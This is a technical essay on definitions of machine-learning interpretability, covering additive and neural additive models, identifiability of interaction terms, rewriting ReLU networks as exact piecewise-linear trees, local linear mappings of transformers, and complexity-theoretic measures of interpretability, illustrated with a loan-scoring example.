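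Some mappings have no additive form. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a patient whose risk depends on a combination of two biomarkers, neither of which predicts anything on its own. Suppose the risk is high if exactly one is raised and low otherwise. An additive score would have to put both high-risk combinations above some threshold and both low-risk combinations below it. But each of the four values (first biomarker raised or normal, second biomarker raised or normal) contributes once to the high-risk pair and once to the low-risk pair, so the two pairs have the same total whatever curves the model uses, and no threshold can separate them. Sparsity can make this worse, since many sparse methods screen the inputs one at a time and would drop both biomarkers before trying them together.

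The loan network is small and monotonic but not additive, so whether it counts as interpretable depends on which constraints the lender lists.

### What a person grasps in four kinds of model

The philosopher Tim Räz examines why certain restricted forms help people. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) distinguishes understanding the function that a model computes from understanding the model's inner workings, and concentrates on the function. Räz puts this more bluntly in the preprint, *ML Interpretability* (Räz, 2022), writing that "we are not aiming to understand the computations". Räz argues that most people affected by a model care about what it predicts, and that nobody can explain why a model behaves as it does without first knowing what it does. Like Beisbart, Räz thinks a person understands a function if they can work out how changing the input would change the output, but a person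 can also grasp a function by picturing its general behaviour without calculating.

In a linear model, changing an input by a given amount has the same effect on the output in every case, so a person who knows how much a missed payment lowers one applicant's score knows how much it lowers every applicant's. The person can also consider each input separately and add up the contributions.

A decision tree has the formula f(x) = Σ cᵢ·I(x in Rᵢ), where the Rᵢ are regions of possible inputs, cᵢ is the prediction in region Rᵢ, and I is 1 if the input lies in that region and 0 otherwise. A person can't infer the tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, so they have to start from the whole division into regions. This division is easy to describe if each region corresponds to a short series of yes-or-no answers. That is only the case for small trees, since a tree that can grow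 without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly.

Räz points out that the only functions that both linear models and small trees can represent are constants, which give the same prediction for every input. Small trees are generally not linear, continuous or monotonic. So if linear models and small trees are both interpretable, no simple mathematical property of the function can make them so.

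Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) combine the two approaches. They are built from hinges, which are functions of the form max(0, x − t) or max(0, t − x), where x is one input and t is a value of that input in the data. The method adds up hinges and products of hinges, then removes the terms that contribute least. In the loan network, h2 = max(0, x2 − 1) is a hinge, but h1 = max(0, x1 − 2·x2) is not, because where it bends depends on both inputs. To read a MARS model, a person groups the terms by the inputs they contain. Terms with one input can be drawn on a line chart and terms with two on a heatmap, but terms with three or more are hard to draw.

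Generalised additive models keep the inputs separate but replace the straight lines with curves, so the formula is a constant plus one curve for each input. Because the inputs don't interact, an extra missed payment still has the same effect at every income, but the third may have a larger effect than the first. The person now needs a chart for each input instead of a single number, and the curve can have almost any shape. MARS, by contrast, allows some interactions but builds the model from simple pieces.

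Räz uses these cases to identify four properties that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger size, more irregular curves, and interactions among more inputs. Deep networks have all four. Other models can be harder to grasp in some of these respects and easier in others. A small tree may involve interactions among five inputs and still be easier to read than an additive model with 30 irregular curves, so Räz doubts that there is a single scale of interpretability.

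### Neural additive models

Neural networks can supply the curves of an additive model. A neural additive model, a design that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2021, has the form

f(x) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ),

where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a separate neural network that receives only the input xᵢ. Training adjusts all these subnetworks together so that their sum fits the data.

Suppose the lender builds such a model for income and missed payments, and gives each subnetwork two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. Each subnetwork then has 261 parameters, and the whole model has 523. Nobody could say what a weight in the second layer means, and the units can be reordered and rescaled like those of any ReLU network. But the only input to f2 is the number of missed payments, so if no applicant has missed more than ten, f2 can produce at most 11 different numbers. The lender can print these on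 a card and draw f1 as a curve. To score an applicant, a person reads one number from the card and one from the curve and adds them to b. The same calculation with the original weights would take nearly 1,000 operations.

The example suggests that parameters don't matter as long as people can see the mapping. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) accept this in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, where their definition imposes "no requirement to understand the role and meaning of all model parameters".

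That seems right about the values of the weights but not about which weights exist. The two charts describe the model completely only because no weight connects income to the subnetwork for missed payments. A similar chart drawn from the original loan network at one income would be wrong at many other incomes, and the chart would not show this. A reader of a neural additive model can ignore all 523 parameters only after someone has checked how they are connected.

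### One interaction with two accounts

The problem of identifiability also arises when researchers read the curves instead of the weights. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) starts with the simplest case, in which adding 5 to every value of f1 and subtracting 5 from every value of f2 changes both charts but none of the predictions. This does little harm, because the shapes stay the same and researchers can rule out such shifts by requiring each curve to average zero.

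Interactions cause more trouble. Many additive models include some terms that depend on two inputs, which they need for cases like the biomarkers. Suppose missed payments matter less for people with high incomes, and the lender uses the score x1 − 2·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2. It could present this score in either of two ways:

| | Income term | Missed-payments term | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account | x1 | −2·x2 | 0.1·x1·x2 |
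| Second account | x1 | +x2 | 0.1·x1·x2 − 3·x2 |

For an applicant at (5, 2), the first account gives 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 5 + 2 − 5 = 2, and the two agree for every other applicant too. But the chart for missed payments slopes down in one account and up in the other. *SCAN* (2026) gives a similar example, x1 + x2 + x1·x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1·(x2 + 2), and concludes that researchers can't interpret such terms directly.

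The usual remedy is to require that every term average zero over each of its inputs while the others stay fixed. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) calls this the sum-to-zero condition and builds it into the network, while *SCAN* applies a version of it after training. If the lender's applicants have an average income of 40,000 and one missed payment on average, the only account that meets the condition is

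2.4 + 1.1·(x1 − 4) − 1.6·(x2 − 1) + 0.1·(x1 − 4)·(x2 − 1).

A missed payment now has a main effect of −1.6 points. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents an exact algorithm that converts tree-based models into this form. On several real datasets, the charts before and after conversion differed widely and sometimes contradicted each other.

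However, the answer depends on the applicants. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the terms are unique only for a given distribution of the inputs. If a private bank uses the same score for clients with an average income of 100,000, the main effect of a missed payment becomes −1.0. The two institutions would give any applicant the same score but publish different charts. Each chart is correct if read as an average over a particular group of people.

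Correlated inputs are harder to handle, as with linear scores, because no such convention can separate their effects. In additive models the problem also arises when a curve of one input can approximate a curve of another, which is called concurvity. Zhang and colleagues trained neural additive models on artificial data with seven inputs, of which only X1, X5 and X6 directly affected the outcome. X5 was roughly the square of X3. A model with the three correct inputs had a test error of 0.528, and one with X3 in place of X5 had an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between random seeds. Each model has three clear charts, but the test errors give little reason to choose one set over the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one.

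### A checklist for insurance prices

Laub and colleagues show how a list of constraints works in practice. They argue that an insurer's model should meet six requirements, some for the sake of interpretability and some for practical reasons:

- It shows exactly how each input affects the output.
- It shows which inputs interact and how.
- It allows the insurer to rank inputs by importance.
- It includes only important inputs.
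- It is monotonic where experts expect it to be.
- It changes smoothly.

Their model is a neural additive model with extra subnetworks for pairs of inputs. Its structure meets the first two requirements. For the third, they measure how much each term varies across the data. They make the model sparse by dropping inputs whose curves barely vary and then adding the pairs that reduce the error most. A penalty on sharp bends keeps the curves smooth.

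To enforce monotonicity, some subnetworks are replaced with a grid of heights joined by straight lines. After every training step, the software adjusts the heights so that none is lower than the one before it on the grid. Each parameter is the height of the curve at one point, so its meaning is obvious, unlike that of the parameters in the remaining subnetworks.

Laub and colleagues tested the model by predicting the number of claims on 163,212 Belgian car insurance policies. They kept 7 of 11 inputs, dropping sex among others, and 5 of 21 possible pairs, so 12 charts describe the whole model. Its error on unseen policies, measured by negative log-likelihood, was 0.3788, compared with 0.3795 for an ordinary neural network and 0.3803 for a generalised linear model, the industry's standard tool. These differences are below half a percent and come from a single split of the data. They are good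 evidence that the constraints did little harm to accuracy here, but weak evidence that they improved it.

Laub and colleagues' treatment of identifiability is less convincing. They say that identifiability is "not directly related to interpretability", although they add conditions meant to separate the terms. Each term must average zero overall, and each input's own curve must be uncorrelated with the pair terms that contain that input. But a curve that is zero everywhere is uncorrelated with everything, so if the inputs are independent, an input's entire effect could move into a pair term without breaking any of these conditions.

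Something like this may have happened in the Belgian model. Once it included pairs of variables, the separate curves for driver's age, car's age, latitude and longitude became much less important. Laub and colleagues reply that latitude and longitude are more informative together, which is surely true. But some of the change could depend on which term an effect is assigned to, which would affect the ranking that their third requirement calls for.

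### Who chooses the constraints

An obvious objection to this kind of definition is that people choose the constraints by convention. The Belgian data do not show that 12 charts are acceptable and 40 are not, and Laub and colleagues leave the number of terms to the insurer's judgement. Räz explains that a principled threshold is unlikely because it would require a single scale of interpretability and a reason for choosing a particular point on it. The conflicts between his four dimensions make even the scale doubtful.

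Rudin and colleagues reply that performance measures also depend on the problem. Researchers choose among accuracy, precision and many other measures, and nobody expects a complete list. Constraints have to vary in the same way. Sparsity helps people read a model of loan records, but using only a few pixels would hardly make a classifier of photographs more interpretable.

This explains well why constraints differ between fields. It is less helpful within a field, because a lender that wanted to keep a complicated model could write an undemanding list of constraints. If the list required only that the model be monotonic in income, a network with a million weights could pass. Rudin would place such a network at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, well short of full transparency, but the definition doesn't set the point on that spectrum where a black box begins.

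Rudin and colleagues also concede that a solution to their optimisation problem may not be interpretable enough to use. If so, obeying the constraints isn't enough to make a model interpretable. The constraints are meant to help people understand the model, and someone still has to check that they do, as Slack and colleagues did when they asked people to work through small models. Räz finds the variety harmless. Mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check each proof. Similarly, it can be quite clear what a person understands about a particular additive model or tree.

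### How much accuracy the constraints cost

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance far more by reading its models and correcting the data. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally had no advantage on tabular data with meaningful columns, and that it was often hard to beat even logistic regression.

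Newer results are less favourable. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares many methods on four collections of classification datasets. The unrestricted methods include CatBoost, which adds up many trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, and TabICLv2, a pretrained network that takes the labelled records as part of its input. The restricted methods include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from trees and can include pairs of features. The last column averages over all 386 evaluations.

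| Accuracy (%) | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Neural additive model | 82.7 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |

The EBM is only about 1 point behind CatBoost on average, and on two of the four collections they are practically equal. It is 3.5 points behind TabICLv2. Most of the gap between restricted and unrestricted models on tables is thus recent and due to pretrained networks. Logistic regression is far behind everything else. The gaps are wider for predicting quantities, where the EBM's average error on 119 datasets was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's. Eisenberg and colleagues limited training to 1,600 rows per dataset,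 so the gaps might differ with more data. A comparison on fixed datasets also can't test Rudin's claim that people improve the data after reading a model.

Krishnamoorthy found a small loss in performance with a much more compact model, which looks for pairs of inputs that are informative together and limits the total number of terms. On 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial tests of interactions, its AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was within 1.4 points of that of boosted trees, with 14 to 28 times fewer components. The model did worse when the outcome depended on three or more inputs jointly, as expected from its form.

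The choice of restriction can matter as much as the decision to restrict the model. Billa et al. compared 16 restricted methods on 216 datasets but included no unrestricted model. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were clearly the best at predicting quantities, and linear models were the worst. EBMs were also slightly ahead in classification, but the results of most methods overlapped too much to give a stable ranking.

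A model can obey a constraint on its form without becoming much easier to understand, as Eisenberg and colleagues' own method shows. It averages 83.4% in the same comparison, 1.1 points behind TabICLv2, and gives every case a linear score whose contributions add up exactly. But it fits a new linear score for each case, using up to 400 records that the pretrained network represents as similar. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how the inputs affected which records were selected, and that an input with a weight of zero may still have influenced the result. On Räz's account, the main advantage of linear models was that what a person learned about one applicant also held for the next, and this method loses that advantage. If every case can have its own formula, any black box would meet the constraint, because a constant equal to its output is a linear formula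 for that one case.

All three comparisons concern tables. For images, sound and text, Rudin and colleagues accepted in 2021 that neural networks had the advantage, but cited several image classifiers that gained interpretability without losing accuracy, for example by comparing a picture with past cases. They call a model partially interpretable if people can understand only some of its calculation, which is generally true of these classifiers. The stricter constraints fit images, sound and text badly. An additive model of a photograph would score each pixel separately, and an additive model of word counts would give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

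## Rewriting a deep network as an exact piecewise formula

Any ReLU network, however deep, can be rewritten as a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch, without changing its outputs. A lender that accepts only decision trees and linear formulas would have to reject the loan network as it stands, but could accept the same network rewritten as a tree. Anyone who defines interpretability by form therefore has to say which of a network's forms counts.

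### The loan network as a tree

A ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0. In the loan network, h1 is x1 − 2·x2 if x1 > 2·x2 and 0 if not, and h2 is x2 − 1 if x2 > 1 and 0 if not. Two yes-or-no tests therefore determine which units are on. In each of the four possible cases, the score h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5 becomes an ordinary linear formula:

| | x2 > 1 | x2 ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 > 2·x2 | x1 − 4·x2 + 1.5 | x1 − 2·x2 − 0.5 |
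| x1 ≤ 2·x2 | 1.5 − 2·x2 | −0.5 |

The applicant at (7, 2) passes both tests, since 7 is more than 4 and 2 is more than 1. The formula for that case gives 7 − 8 + 1.5 = 0.5, the same score as the network.

This form makes it easier to see that the lender refuses everyone whose income is 20,000 or less per missed payment, because both formulas in the bottom row are negative wherever they apply. The test x1 > 2·x2 combines two inputs, whereas each question in the original loan tree was about only one.

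Deeper networks need one more step per layer. Suppose the lender adds a second layer containing the unit max(0, h1 − h2 − 1). For applicants who pass the first two tests, h1 − h2 − 1 equals x1 − 3·x2, so the next test is whether x1 > 3·x2. For those who pass only the first, the next test is whether x1 > 2·x2 + 1. For everyone else, the new unit is off. Three tests could give eight branches, but two are impossible, so the tree has six leaves.

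This works at any depth because a piecewise linear function of a piecewise linear function is itself piecewise linear, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the formula for each case directly. With two hidden layers, the weights on the inputs are

w·D₂·W₁·D₁·W₀,

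where W₀ and W₁ are the grids of weights leading into the two hidden layers and w lists the output weights. D₁ and D₂ keep the units that are on and replace the others with zero. A similar product gives the constant.

### Whether interpretability belongs to the form or the mapping

The tree and the loan network are the same mapping. If one form of a mapping is interpretable and another is not, interpretability is a property of the form. The loan network is not an example of such a mapping, because both of its forms are easy to read.

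A better test is a network that computes the linear loan score in a disguised form. If z is that score, the two-unit network max(0, z) − max(0, −z) always outputs z. A lender could disguise the score further by adding up 500 such pairs, each with its own z, chosen so that the 500 values sum to the loan score, and then shuffling the 1,000 units. Few people would recognise the score from the weights, but exact rewriting would reduce the network to three numbers.

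So interpretability is a property of the form in which a model is written, at least on any definition that depends on what a person can read or calculate, such as simulatability. Räz's account seems to conflict with this because it concerns the function a model computes. But a person has to grasp a function through some formula, chart or description. The two views are compatible if a function counts as understandable when somebody can find a readable form of it. Calling a deep network a black box then means only that nobody has found such a form yet.

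Gambhir and colleagues treat interpretability as a property of the form in which a function is written, but they compare it to the length of the shortest program that computes the function. That length is the same for every form of the function, so by that measure the 1,000-unit network and the three-term score would be equally interpretable.

### Counting the regions

However, the rewritten tree is readable only when it is small. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which a network computes one linear formula, and the number of regions roughly indicates how large the tree would be.

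With two inputs, each unit in a single layer draws a line across the plane of possible inputs. The first line makes two regions out of one. Each further line crosses at most all the earlier ones, so the hundredth line adds at most 100 regions. The maximum for 100 units is 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051. For m units and n inputs, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general maximum as

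C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of m. With ten inputs instead of two, the same 100 units can make 19,415,908,147,836 regions. A person who read one formula per second would need more than 600,000 years to get through them.

Depth can raise the maximum further. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of an input, which folds the negative half of the number line onto the positive half. Any boundary a later layer creates on the folded line then appears in both halves of the original.

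Suppose we arrange the 100 units in four layers of 25, again with two inputs. Each of the first three layers can fold each input 12 times, which makes 144 squares that the later layers treat alike. Together, the three layers make 144³ squares, or about 3 million, and the last layer can cut each one into 326 regions. The network can therefore have at least 973,430,784 regions. The upper limit for any arrangement of 100 ReLU units is 2^100, about 10^30, because each unit is either on or off.

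In the cases researchers have measured, trained networks fall far short of these figures. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the regions along straight lines through the space of possible images. The count stayed close to the number of units throughout training. They also took a known network that uses only 3n + 4 units to produce a zigzag with 2^n teeth, and added a little random noise to its weights, which destroyed most of the teeth. Extreme counts therefore require very precise weights, which training is unlikely to find.

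In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick counted activation regions, the sets of inputs for which the same units are on. A network always has at least as many activation regions as linear regions. For example, the two-unit network that hides the loan score has two activation regions but only one linear region. On flat slices through the space of images, they found about N²/2 activation regions for a network with N units, whatever its depth. For 100 units, that is about 5,000 regions, whereas four layers of 25 units could produce nearly 200,000 times as many.

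The full tree could still be too large to read, because the slices were two-dimensional while the images had 784 pixels. For a network with n inputs and N units, where N is much larger than n, Hanin and Rolnick estimate N^n/n! regions, which comes to about 28 trillion for ten inputs and 100 units. They found that depth adds few regions in practice, but extra inputs still add an enormous number.

Later work suggests that the raw count of regions also exaggerates how much there is to learn. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports a 2022 finding that many regions of trained networks are redundant because they have similar formulas, and an earlier finding that training settings affect the number and size of regions. Similarly, the zigzag with n = 10 has 1,024 teeth and therefore a long tree, but one sentence and a small drawing would describe it completely.

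### Unwrapped networks and very large trees

Sudjianto and colleagues, some of whom worked at the bank Wells Fargo, wanted to make the rewriting useful in practice. Their software lists only the regions that contain training data. They argue that studying every possible region would be unrealistic and unnecessary.

One example in the paper used credit data on 9,871 people from the scoring company FICO, with 35 inputs and a network of four layers of 40 units each. The network was trained on 80% of the data, about 7,900 people, and the software found 7,423 linear formulas, nearly one per person. In 98.2% of the regions, there was only one person or everyone had the same outcome.

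The lender's network has 6,401 parameters, and nobody can read it. The unwrapped version has 7,423 formulas with 36 numbers each, or about 267,000 numbers in total, roughly 40 times as many as the network. It is exact, and each formula is as readable as any linear score with 35 inputs, but nobody has time to read them all.

Sudjianto and colleagues recognise the problem. They doubt that the formulas for very small regions are reliable and propose merging those regions with their neighbours, which they say can even improve predictions. Merging different formulas changes the mapping, so the lender would be reading a different model from the one it trained, though this may well be a good way to build a readable model.

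The full list can still be useful even if no one reads it line by line. If an input's coefficient is not negative in any formula, raising that input never lowers the score. A computer can check this for thousands of formulas. However, a list limited to regions with training data can't guarantee this, because the coefficient might be negative in a region that no past borrower occupied.

Aytekin (2022) drew a much stronger conclusion in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*. The abstract of the first version says that networks with piecewise linear units are "indeed interpretable by design" and that their equivalence to decision trees makes the black-box view obsolete. The equivalence is correct, but the conclusion follows only if every decision tree is interpretable, and Lipton had already explained why that is false.

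*Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) attributes the readability of trees to two features: a prediction depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions, and each decision uses the input directly. In the exact tree for the FICO network, an applicant could face 160 tests, one for each unit, and each would involve a weighted sum of 35 facts. Working through them would take about 11,400 operations, compared with about 12,600 for the network itself. The tree is hardly any quicker to follow, and it is vastly longer to write down. (The 2017 paper trains a smaller tree to imitate the network, which gives up exactness.)

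In the final version, from two weeks later, Aytekin acknowledges that the tree can become intractably large, since a first layer with 64 filters already implies at least 2^64 branches. Removing impossible and redundant branches helps in small cases. For a network that approximates y = x², it reduced the tree from 16 leaves to 5. Aytekin also extends the claim to smooth units, but only by allowing an infinitely wide tree, which could represent any black box by giving every possible input its own leaf.

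Newer conversion methods are faster but produce equally unwieldy trees. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) call trees more interpretable only "if small enough". Their trees for networks with layers of 8 and 4 units had between 39 and 398 nodes, but one for a network with layers of 64 and 32 units had 7,638,684 nodes. They therefore summarise the tree by calculating how much each input matters, either for one decision or overall.

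Converting a network into an exact tree also provides a test of post-hoc explanations. The tree and the network are the same mapping, so a method meant to explain the mapping should give the same answer for both. The tree can also be useful to engineers even if nobody reads it. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses such trees so that software can verify a controller's behavior faster.

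Converting a tree into a network shows how much shorter the network form can be. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, prove that M units are enough to represent a certain kind of tree with 2^M leaves, so twenty units can represent such a tree with more than a million leaves. A short form can be hard to understand because it encodes many cases in few numbers. Writing out the cases removes that difficulty but makes the formula very long.

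### Why transformers have no linear regions

None of these exact conversions applies to current language models, which are mostly transformers, networks built around attention heads. Three of their standard operations bend the mapping smoothly instead of at sharp boundaries:

- Softmax turns a head's comparison scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total.
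- Attention and gated units multiply together quantities that both depend on the input.
- Normalisation divides a list of values by a measure of their overall size.

A single product of two inputs is enough to rule out linear regions. In the earlier score x1 − 2·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2, each missed payment changes the total by −2 + 0.1·x1, so its effect changes with any change in income, and no region, however small, has a single linear formula. A lender could approximate the curved surface with many flat pieces, but could not match it exactly.

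*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write a language model's output for one particular prompt as an exact linear function of the input. The method runs the model on the prompt, records the attention weights, gates and normalising factors, then treats them as constants. The remaining calculation is linear, with one grid of coefficients for each token. Multiplying each token's list of input numbers by its grid and adding the results reproduces the model's output. In the revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the relative error was below 10^-13 for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

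The loan score with the multiplication shows the uses and limits of such a formula. An applicant at (5, 2) scores 2. We can freeze either factor in the product at its current value, or use the true rates of change at that point.

| Linear formula | Score at (5, 2) | Effect of 10,000 more income | Effect of one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Missed payments frozen: 1.2·x1 − 2·x2 | 2 | +1.2 | −2 |
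| Income frozen: x1 − 1.5·x2 | 2 | +1 | −1.5 |
| True rates of change: 1.2·x1 − 1.5·x2 | 3 | +1.2 | −1.5 |

Both frozen formulas reproduce the score exactly, but they give different effects for income and missed payments, and each has one of the two effects wrong. So reproducing the score is weak evidence that a formula's coefficients are right. The last formula has the correct effects but gives the wrong score unless we add a constant of −1.

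Golden's formulas have the same limitation as the frozen ones. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) divides the effect of changing a token into the change in the information attention carries and the change in the weights that direct it. Freezing the weights removes the second change. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) therefore treats frozen attention as an approximation when calculating rates of change. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) instead calculates the true rates of change for single layers of Llama, OLMo and Gemma models, but these rates describe only infinitesimal changes to the input.

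### What a formula for one prompt is worth

Golden acknowledges most of this. Even the first version, despite its title, says that the formula fails in the neighbourhood of the prompt. The revised version describes the models as "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, meaning that every prompt needs its own formula. The formulas are also huge. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token by 3,072 numbers, so the formula for an eight-token prompt has about 75 million coefficients.

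Most of those coefficients are redundant, because a few directions account for most of what each grid does. Golden translated these directions into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B gave words such as "bridge", "highway" and "only", which was the model's prediction. The early layers gave nothing intelligible, and some directions in later layers gave words like "Saddam" and "Kuwait", which have no obvious connection to a bridge in California.

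Golden also took the coefficients from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and applied them to other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests the coefficients carry some meaning beyond the prompt they came from. But Golden presents these as pilot results, with one example for each of three models. If a grid has only one strong direction, it will push almost any input the same way, so the experiment may amount to adding a fixed "bridge" signal, which researchers could already do.

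Golden argues that the formula's failure near a prompt matters less for language models because their inputs are words, which occupy separate points with nothing meaningful between them. That is a fair reply about tiny changes to the input, but people usually want to know what would happen if one word were different. The new prompt has its own formula, which someone has to compute by running the model again. By Beisbart's standard, a formula that can't be used to predict the effect of such a change doesn't give much understanding of why the output arose.

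ReLU networks do better here, though perhaps not by much. Each formula holds throughout a region, so it correctly predicts the effect of any change to the input that stays inside that region. But Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary was about 1 divided by the number of units, so in large networks each formula may hold only for small changes.

It might still be possible to learn something general by combining many formulas. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025), co-authored by Golden, describes this as exchanging an extremely difficult mathematical problem for a "challenging data problem". Using simulated genetic data, the researchers averaged a ReLU network's coefficients over many cases and recovered the effects of individual genes that they had built into the simulation.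 They could also recover interactions between pairs of genes. Golden hopes to study language models similarly, by computing formulas for many predictions and looking for patterns, but has so far examined only a limited range of short prompts.

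## Definitions by the difficulty of answering questions about a model

Applicants usually want answers to questions, such as which change would have led to approval, rather than a formula for its own sake. Beisbart's test of understanding also depends on whether a person can answer such questions. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a definition by replacing the person with a computer. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about the first class's predictions. This definition makes it possible to prove or refute common beliefs, such as that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks.

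They consider models whose inputs and output are all yes or no, and compare three classes:

- Perceptrons are linear scores with a cut-off, like the linear loan score.
- Decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. No path may ask the same question twice, and every decision tree counts as a diagram.
- ReLU networks here also end in a cut-off.

### Four questions about a majority vote

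Suppose a lender asks whether an applicant has a job, has a clean payment record and owns a home. It writes 1 for yes and 0 for no, and approves anyone with at least two 1s. An applicant at (1, 1, 0) has a job and a clean record but no home, so the lender approves. Barceló and colleagues study four questions, or queries, about predictions like this one:

- Minimum change required: how few inputs have to change to reverse the decision? The answer is one. If the applicant loses the job, the input becomes (0, 1, 0) and the lender refuses.
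- Checking a sufficient reason: does a given set of the applicant's facts guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are? The job and the clean record do, since (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both lead to approval. The job and the lack of a home do not, since (1, 0, 0) leads to refusal.
- Minimum sufficient reason: how small can a sufficient reason be? It needs two facts here, because each fact alone is compatible with a refusal, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 0).
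- Counting completions: if the lender knows only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval? If it knows only that the applicant has a job, three of the four ways do. If it knows only that the applicant has no home, one of the four does.

### Five classes of problems

Anyone can check eight possible applicants by hand, but 100 yes-or-no inputs allow about 10^30. The queries are easy for a class of models only if some method avoids checking every possible input. Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, which here includes the size of the model. Five classes matter for the four queries:

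- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. "Can changing at most three inputs reverse this decision?" is in NP, because a changed application with the opposite result is such a proof.
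- coNP is the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged. "Do these facts guarantee approval?" is in coNP, because a single refused applicant with those facts proves that the answer is no.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there an A such that every B passes some quick test?" For example, "Is there a set of three facts that guarantees approval?" is in Σ₂ᵖ. Proposing a set does not settle the matter quickly, because checking the set is itself a coNP problem.
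- #P contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist.

A problem is hard for a class if a computer can quickly translate every problem in the class into it. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, or equivalently that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved this.

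A class of models C₁ is defined as strictly more interpretable than a class C₂ for a given query if the query for C₁ belongs to a complexity class K₁, the query for C₂ is hard for a complexity class K₂, and K₂ is strictly larger than K₁.

### Results for diagrams, perceptrons and networks

Barceló and colleagues placed each query exactly:

| | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
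| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

If the standard assumptions hold, decision diagrams are more interpretable than networks for all four queries. Perceptrons are more interpretable than networks for the first three and equally interpretable for counting.

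Most queries are easy for perceptrons because a computer can rank the inputs by how much each supports the decision. Suppose a score adds 3 for a job, subtracts 5 for a past default and subtracts 2 for a recent move, and the lender approves at 0 or above. An applicant at (1, 0, 1) has a job, no default and a recent move, and scores 1. Having no default matters most, because a default would lower the score by 5. The job comes next with 3, and the recent move already counts against the applicant. Changing the most important facts first reverses the decision with the fewest changes, and here one default is enough. Fixing the most important facts first gives the smallest sufficient reason. Having no default is not enough alone, since someone with no job and a recent move would score −2, but having no default and a job guarantees a score of at least 1. A computer can sort thousands of inputs this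 way in almost no time.

Counting is different because it depends on how many combinations of weights reach the cut-off. This is equivalent to counting how many selections of items fit into a knapsack, which is #P-complete. But the difficulty comes from weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can go through the inputs one at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total. Counting is therefore easy for Rudin's arrest score, whose weights are between −10 and 10. Even with large weights, a fast method can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for networks.

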